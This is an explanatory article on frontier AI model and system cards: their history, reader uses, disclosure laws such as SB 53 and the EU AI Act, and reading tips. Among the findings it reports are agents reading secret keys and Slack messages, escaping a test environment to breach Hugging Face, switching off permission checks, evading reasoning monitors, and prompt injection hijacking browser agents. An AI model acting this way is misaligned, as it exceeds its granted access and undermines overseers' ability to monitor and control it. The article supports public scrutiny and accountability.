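# Technical reports published with frontier AI models: what they tell general and technical readers, and what they leave out

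## What a model report is and who it is written for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at the time of its release. The company that releases one usually publishes a model report with it, describing what the model can do, how the company tested it for danger and what restrictions the company placed on it. The report may be titled a model card, system card or technical report. Model reports are outsiders' main source of information on models whose inner workings the developers keep secret. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, together published at least three in September 2026.

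### The documents that come with a model

A *model card* is a short, structured summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Anthropic publishes such summaries on its Transparency Hub. The table for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, lists the model's release date and the services that offer it. For test results and acceptable uses, the table only refers readers to longer documents.

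A *system card* is one of those longer documents, and it also covers safeguards and the product around the model. Current examples are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

A *technical report* is closer to a research paper and explains how the developer made the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, published one for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It gives the model's size (671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the computing time used for training.

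Other documents are not tied to a single model. A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A *risk report* gives the developer's overall argument about how dangerous its models are at a given date. Anthropic issued one in August 2026, and the Opus 5.5 card relies on it and updates its argument. In the card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it) as "low" and refers readers to the August report for the reasons.

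The names for these reports are inconsistent. One correction listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changes "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but another, made four days later, still uses the term "Opus 4.5 model card".

Developers and outside testers also publish shorter texts about a release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is a launch announcement that refers readers to the card for details. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a summary of its tests of Opus 5.5 after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the text. OpenAI put the safety overview from the Astra card on its own page and described in a separate post how it had paused certain training for two weeks before the release.

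### How a two-page form became a safety disclosure

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they circulated in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. They asked for one or two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The "factors" heading was central to the proposal. A system that recognises faces may do well on average but badly on darker-skinned women, so the card should give separate results for groups of people and for combinations of groups. One worked example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. The proposal already accepted that some developers could not describe their training data in full, and asked them for a minimum of information instead.

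A model card leaves out the rest of the system the model is part of. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis and wheels, and credit Meta with formalising the documentation of whole systems. The argument was that risk arises at every stage from data to model to product. Meta later published 22 system cards, many of them written to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see.

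Meanwhile, developers of large language models wrote scientific papers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its number of layers and a table of the sources of its training text with their proportions. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware and amount of computing used, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It published exam and benchmark scores and attached a long system card that described how outside experts had tried to draw harmful answers from the model, and compared an early version's replies with those of the version it launched.

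Two of Mitchell's nine headings, model details and training data, shrank to almost nothing, and tests for dangerous abilities, which were not in her proposal, took their place. The leading closed developers have kept to this pattern since, though one document alone may not have caused the change.

Elsewhere, architecture is covered more often than safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90 percent covered architecture, but only about 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The documents also lack a common format. Across their material, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them. Among frontier developers, they found that Meta's documents on Llama 4 emphasised environmental footprint and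 fine-tuning, xAI's on Grok 4.1 emphasised refusals and resistance to attack, and Anthropic's on Claude 4.5 emphasised studies of the model's internals and its possible welfare.

### Four terms that every report uses

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HealthBench Professional, for instance, consists of medical conversations like those clinicians have, with criteria for a good answer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5, after an adjustment that penalises long answers.

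*Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A model solves more problems when it has time to reason and software to run. Elicitation matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test about them regardless of its ability, so developers also test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

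*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released under two names with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra filters that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

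A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 and fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

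### One report from front to back

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has the usual contents of an Anthropic report. It is at least 210 pages long, including a five-page table of contents. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card covers the same subjects in the same order, from the RSP evaluations through cyber and safeguards to agentic safety.

| Part | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
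| Executive summary | 2–5 | Main findings, including results that worsened |
| 1. Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, paid raters, versions tested, outside testers |
| 2. RSP evaluations | 14–44 | Chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, risk from misalignment |
| 3. Cyber | 45–58 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the filters |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections |
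| 5. Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of models that act through software; malicious instructions hidden in what they read |
| 6. Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Deception, sabotage, cheating in training, evasion of oversight |
| 7. Model welfare | 139–165 | What the model expresses about its own circumstances and preferences |
| 8. Capabilities | 166–205 | Benchmark scores in coding, science, office work, medicine and languages |
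| 9. Appendix | from 206 | Interview questions; websites blocked during one benchmark |

The alignment assessment takes 49 pages and the ordinary benchmark scores take 40. Anthropic's account of how it made the model fills part of page 11 and doesn't give the model's size, architecture or amount of training data. Several pages of the alignment assessment cover its reliability, including whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests for dangerous capabilities. The assessment also includes a passage headed "Claude's review of this assessment", which begins on page 93.

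OpenAI's card for Astra is a web page without page numbers. It opens with a seven-point safety overview, followed by a brief section on data and training that describes the data in one sentence. It then covers the controls on Astra's use inside the company, replies to harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, health, factual errors, alignment, and monitorability, meaning how well other systems can detect misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's card covers everyday harmful requests before weapons, whereas Anthropic's card puts weapons near the front.

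A web page also changes more easily. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and revised it on the 9th, the 22nd and the 29th. One revision corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because the company had set up the test wrongly. Others added appendices on two further models and a new product. Anyone who quotes a figure from such a card also needs the version's date.

### Six readers and what each must decide

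A member of the public decides what to trust the model with. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card has a useful finding for that decision, but it doesn't appear until page 4. On factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. A parent would look in the Astra card for the tests with users under 18, where OpenAI found improvement in all six categories, the largest in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

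Journalists must decide which of a company's claims to repeat, and a card can supply information those claims leave out. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Gonzales (2026) wrote for the trade publication eWeek that the more consequential details were in OpenAI's safety disclosures, and pointed to the admission that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. Specialist commentators also use cards this way, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, begins with the card whenever there is one.

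Buyers, such as hospitals and banks, decide whether to install the model and what permissions to give it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful part of a card for buyers, since each weakness suggests a control to add. In one test reported in the Astra card, OpenAI placed the model in simulated office software full of ambiguous instructions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, but the rate of data leaks went from 4.3 to 4.5 percent. A firm can therefore rely on the policy to some extent to prevent unauthorised purchases, but it needs another control to protect confidential files. The tests were deliberately adversarial, so these rates don't predict how often such failures happen in a real office.

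Legislators decide whether to require disclosure, as some laws now do, or leave it to the companies. They need to know which thresholds a model has crossed and what the developer did about it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even for use inside the company. A rule covering only public releases would therefore miss part of the risk. Comparing companies is harder, and Mamirov and colleagues argue that regulators cannot do it reliably without consistent reporting.

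An evaluation researcher, who designs and studies tests of AI models, wants to know how far to trust a result and what to test next. In one of Anthropic's tests, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign and scored within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people, so a researcher would see that a better test is needed.

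A rival developer uses the report to decide which failures to look for in its own models and which safeguards to copy. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, but has not yet established why. Any company with a similar training process can check for the same effect. Developers want to keep architecture and data from rivals more than from any other reader, which is part of why the other five readers do not see them.

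### Findings that would otherwise stay private

The chief strength of these reports is that they disclose bad news nobody outside the company could have found. To estimate how its new model, Astra, would behave in daily work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records, which outsiders don't have, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one from the same point. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI also reports that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

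Anthropic reports that, while monitoring internal use, it found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. The company also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic states that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, in tests without the additional safeguards the company applies in production.

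Developers do choose which bad results to publish, so the published failures give no measure of the unpublished ones. Thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that both Google's brief document on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's much longer card mentioned tests whose results the companies withheld. Still, some disclosures cast doubt on the developer's own safeguards. According to its card for Astra, OpenAI checks the model for misbehaviour partly by having other software read its reasoning, and now runs such monitors wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. The same card reports that Astra sometimes succeeds in evading such monitors when instructed to, and that if later models continue the trend, OpenAI would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

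## Checking that a report exists, is on time and meets the law

Before relying on a model report, a reader should check whether there is one for the exact version of the model, whether the developer published it by the day of release and has revised it since, and whether it covers the product in which the reader uses the model. None of these checks needs technical training. The reader should then find out what the law required the developer to publish, because a gap in a report may be a breach or may be entirely legal.

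### Matching the report to the model

Model names are a poor guide to whether two models are the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a card because they are one model, but Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are different models with different results. The reader therefore needs a report that covers the model by its full name, including its number and any suffix.

The developer may have tested an earlier copy of the model than the one it released, because companies run some of their tests while training is still going on. In a company-by-company table in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that the developer of one model ran its final rounds of safety tests on the released version. If a report has no such statement, its results may not hold for the released model.

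Developers often publish no safety result for a model. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek. The Indian Express reported that the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent.

That percentage depends on how the researchers counted. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), they collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. They recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether people could download it. Then they searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion on topics such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general claims that a model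 had gone through safety training, and they did not apply a result for the main model in a family to its other sizes and versions.

The rule about families lowers the percentage. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety tests only for the largest, just one release in eight counts as having a result, even if most people use the largest. The rule is still right for anyone who uses one of the other seven, since a small model may refuse harmful requests less reliably than a large one. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because the companies name and divide their versions differently. The total also gives a model from 2021 the same weight as one from 2026.

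The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding depends less on how one counts variants. The standard is demanding, since a developer that published tests in only two of the areas would fail it.

The count measures publication, as Baptista's Reuters article *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA* makes clear, so the companies may have run tests without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the size of the gap between the two countries is unknown. Leading American companies have published reports for some of their major launches, but the same strict rule would lower their percentages too. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Adding the 31 makes 844,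 which leaves 13 releases unexplained. These may have come with a general statement about safety and no result, but the press accounts do not confirm this.

One statement that fails the test comes from DeepSeek. In a general document about its models, the company says that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, and admits that it cannot fully prevent false answers. Arab 48 points out that this differs from publishing a result that a reader can tie to a particular release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the company tested DeepSeek V3.2 for safety. The article accepts that V3.2 is probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Its concern is a later model that is, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to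 produce child sexual abuse material, and that still circulates even though it was eventually pulled. A missing report therefore matters more for a downloadable model than for one that runs only on the developer's servers, where the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

### Comparing the dates

A late report may satisfy a researcher, but a hospital that installed the model in the first week had to decide without it. In the SemiAnalysis count, only nine of the 31 results were available by launch.

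Developers outside China also publish reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. A short model card followed in mid-April, and the detailed technical report came in mid-June, when Google declared the model ready for general use. People could use the model for about three weeks without any safety document and for about twelve weeks without a detailed one. Google said the delay was because the release was experimental. That is a weak reason from the user's side, since an experimental model that anyone can use gives the same answers as a finished one. A report's delay therefore runs from the first day outsiders could use the model, whether the developer called it a preview, a beta or a launch.

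Next, the reader should look for a dated list of revisions, which shows whether a figure quoted in the press is still current. Revisions can make a report more accurate, as OpenAI's correction of Astra's HealthBench scores did. If the developer keeps no list, the reader can compare the page with older, dated copies in the Internet Archive. The reader can also check whether the developer has updated the model since the last revision, because a company can replace a model without changing its name or its report.

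### Products built on the model

Many people use a model only through an agent, a product in which the model carries out tasks of several steps with little human help, such as booking travel in a web browser. A report on the model may not include tests of the agent. The AI Agent Index, a project led from Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from outside testing.

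Apart from the Chinese ones, almost all these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Readers can therefore usually find a report on the underlying model, but not evidence about what the product adds to it. Leon Staufer, who led the update, says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by dealing only with the model. The planning software, tools, memory and permissions around it also affect safety. For example, security researchers showed in 2025 that malicious content on a web page could hijack a browser agent into executing commands. Testing a chatbot without web access would reveal little about this risk, because the chatbot is not exposed to the attack.

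Safety information is scarcest for products that act with the least supervision. It was missing for 64 percent of the relevant entries on browser agents and 63 percent on business agents, compared with 43 percent on chat agents. The researchers judged that 13 of the 30 products had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. The Index covers products from companies worth more than a billion dollars, so lack of money is unlikely to explain the gaps. Its figures are almost a year old, and some developers may have published more since.

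A product's maker should be able to tell a buyer which model and version the product uses, and the buyer can then find that model's report. If the product has no card of its own, the buyer can check the model report for tests with tools and permissions similar to the product's. A hospital whose agent reads incoming email, for instance, would look for tests with malicious instructions hidden in messages. If there are none, the hospital has to run its own tests or restrict what the agent can do.

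### What California requires

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, no American or European law yet required a report of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required one since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

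The first threshold is high. A common way to estimate the computation used in training is to multiply the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold, so the state would not require a report on the model even if DeepSeek sold it there.

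The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It must publish the framework itself too. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that developers who already disclose all this in a system card or model card comply without publishing a separate document.

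The law does much less to control the quality of reports. California State Assembly staff wrote in their analysis of the bill that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A report with little detail can therefore be legal, as can one that doesn't mention medical errors or bias. Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers who find a gap can look for that explanation.

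Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* describes these summaries as confidential. Frontier developers also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), so the public won't learn whose models caused the incidents.

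Yet the definition of an incident is narrow. In The National Law Review's summary, it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would not meet the loss-of-control criterion, though it might still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to get out. The transparency report doesn't close this gap, because a developer has to publish one only when it deploys a model, and one of the two models involved was unreleased.

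### Europe and New York

Under the European Union's AI Act, more of the material goes to officials. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and supply separate information to firms that build products on the model. They must publish a summary of the training content. Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* describes California's own disclosure law on that subject. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. DeepSeek-V3, at about a third of the EU threshold, would fall below this line as well.

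Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter prepare a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model with systemic risk, in which they describe the model, their risk analysis and their safeguards, and justify the decision to release. They give this report to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. They have to publish a summary only if, and as far as, that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may never see the fullest report on a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

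New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, so it will also require developers to provide a published framework and reports at release. The main differences are that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, where California normally allows 15 days, and that New York can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones.

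| Law | Published | For officials only |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework; transparency report at deployment | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; individual incident reports |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Summary of training content; in some cases a summary of the framework and model report | Technical documentation on request; full model report; incident reports |
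| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Safety framework; report at deployment | Incident reports, within 72 hours |

SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and that the country's latest safety framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities. Most of the omissions the firm counted were therefore probably legal where the developers are based.

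### Whether anyone enforces the rules

The laws seem to have had some effect on what companies publish. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies might have updated their frameworks even without the deadlines.

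The most thorough study of how SB 53 should work is *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026 by Ziosi and twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by having companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check the claims. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

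The Carnegie study is mostly a guide for officials who still have to make basic choices, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort incoming incident reports. It does not record violations or fines. Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a critical first step. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They know the law well, but some are close to those it affects. One has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.

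Critics doubt the "verify" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to 1 million dollars per violation. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 secures "disclosure of intentions" where the risk calls for verified compliance. The Carnegie paper also supports stronger checks, and treats the present law as a source of evidence for later ones. But unchecked evidence is a weak basis for the next law, which is a reason to build the means of verification early.

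An early dispute over SB 53 shows how hard it is to establish a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards its own framework called for. The law allows such a claim because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute depended largely on whether the model could work on its own for long stretches. OpenAI considered its framework ambiguous about when the safeguards were required, and said that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Because a company writes its own framework, it can word it loosely, which makes it hard for an outsider who finds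 a mismatch with the model report to prove a violation.

By mid-November 2026 there was no public report of a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but on other grounds. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, public nuisance and breach of the Unfair Competition Law. Under the second, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The state is asking for 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, as well as court orders and the surrender of profits. No court has ruled on the claims. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles out one company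 for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack.

The complaint also gives a rare view of what officials know and readers of model reports may not. According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and they don't amount to 80 confirmed attacks. The state argues that the total may understate the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of leaving detailed questions unanswered.

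Two days after the suit, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a stricter law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises them. The state would take over setting baseline safety standards from the companies, require independent testing during training as well as at deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. Until legislators adopt these proposals, developers in California decide for themselves how much testing to do before they write their reports.

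## Reading a report without technical training

A typical system card takes more than an hour to read from start to finish. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, written for the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted roughly 476,000 words across 22 model cards and system cards. The system cards alone average about 30,700 words. At 240 words a minute, a fair speed for ordinary prose, a card of that length takes just over two hours. Tables and unfamiliar terms slow most people down.

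For a reader with one hour and no technical training, the most useful parts are the summary, the release decision, the stated limits, the results that got worse and the account of outside testing, in that order.

### How to spend the hour

A reader should be able to find the risk classification, meaning which of the developer's capability thresholds the model has passed, within ten minutes of opening the summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra explains its classification in ordinary language. A "Critical" rating for cybersecurity means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If a summary gives only a level's name, the reader should look up the definition in the developer's safety framework, because companies use the same word differently.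 OpenAI uses "Critical" for its highest level of danger, while Google calls all its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

A reader can spend the next ten minutes on the release decision, which covers who may use the model and with what restrictions. Restrictions show which abilities worried the developer enough to act. Anthropic, for example, says in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it released the model in two forms because of the model's powerful capabilities. Sometimes the decision is in a separate post. Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and that a programme called Daybreak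 Blue would later widen access for defenders. A buyer should check which form of the model produced the test results, since the form on sale may refuse some of the tested tasks.

The stated limits are worth about fifteen minutes, which the reader can spend looking for intended uses and known failures. Google opens its short cards, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), with a standard note promising "essential information" that includes known limitations and safety performance. Under "model dependencies", Google notes in the same card that it based Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the older model's card may be worth a look too.

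Some stated limits are more useful than others. In the card for Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model, Google lists hallucinations (false statements made with confidence), occasional slowdowns, and knowledge that ends in March 2026. The date helps anyone asking about a law or a medicine that may have changed since then. The warning about hallucinations applies to every current model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A limit is most useful when it names a situation. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra still leaked data in simulated office work after receiving a written policy.

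A reader can spend another fifteen minutes looking for results that worsened. Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, and a decline can appear under a reassuring headline. Searching the document for "worse", "regression", "higher than", "less often" and "however" finds many of these results quickly. In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, searching for "higher than" leads to a sentence in the summary about risk, which the next part of this section explains in plain terms. Searching for "incident" also helps, because developers mention some of what went wrong during testing only in passing.

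A reader can spend the last ten minutes on outside testing. Even readers who can't judge the tests can note who carried them out and which dangers they examined. The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list a general account of independent testing starting on page 19, with separate passages for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation on pages 30, 38 and 52. If a danger that matters to the reader has no such passage, the evidence on it probably comes from the developer alone.

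### Three phrases in plain terms

Some of the most important sentences in these documents use everyday words in a special sense.

On 7 August 2026, four weeks before it released Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model. This means that OpenAI no longer had enough evidence to show that Astra fell below the threshold. The phrase does not mean that OpenAI had already established that Astra was above it. Nor does it mean that the chance was remote, as it often does in conversation. By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

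Google's wording changed in a similar direction between two models. In its February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted on the website ConductAtlas, Google wrote that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for cyber abilities but was still below the critical level. In October, Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was "approaching" the first critical level for cyberattacks. It had become less sure that its best model fell well short. The October statement doesn't mean that Argon had reached that level, and it describes the model without safeguards, whereas the public uses it with them.

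**"Does not advance the capability frontier"** is a phrase Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, comparing it with the company's own most capable model. It means roughly that the company already has a stronger model and has already assessed it. The new model may still be better than the one it replaces, and it may still be harmful.

In its July card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports that the model improved on Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long office tasks but was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low risk of the kind in question, and it found "no new concerning alignment properties" in Opus 5. The verdict on Opus 5 therefore depends partly on the verdict on Fable 5, so it helps to check whether Anthropic has since changed its assessment of Fable 5.

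The Sonnet 5 card reports "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models." This means Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the model would cause a catastrophe by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, though slightly more likely than with earlier Sonnet models. The rating does not cover misuse by criminals or ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong dosage or a deleted file, and users may still encounter many of these mistakes.

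"Very low" is also a judgement in words that a reader can't turn into a percentage, and it can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic later moved from "very low" to "low", which the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency had reported in July 2026 that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude models had breached three outside organisations during such tests. Anthropic had become less confident, which is different from finding each new model more dangerous than the last.

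### Short formats and what they lose

Campsie and colleagues set out to fit the most useful parts of a release, including caveats, onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The resulting set, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now has 28 cards, which visitors can filter by company and compare.

The trading card for Astra has an overall capability rating of 99, labels for reasoning, mathematics and agentic work, a short description and some benchmark scores. The description does mention that Astra leaves substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes. The most striking score is 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out unfamiliar games, but the card doesn't give the test conditions. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7 percent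 with the standard software. Anyone comparing Astra with another company's model needs the second figure, which the card omits.

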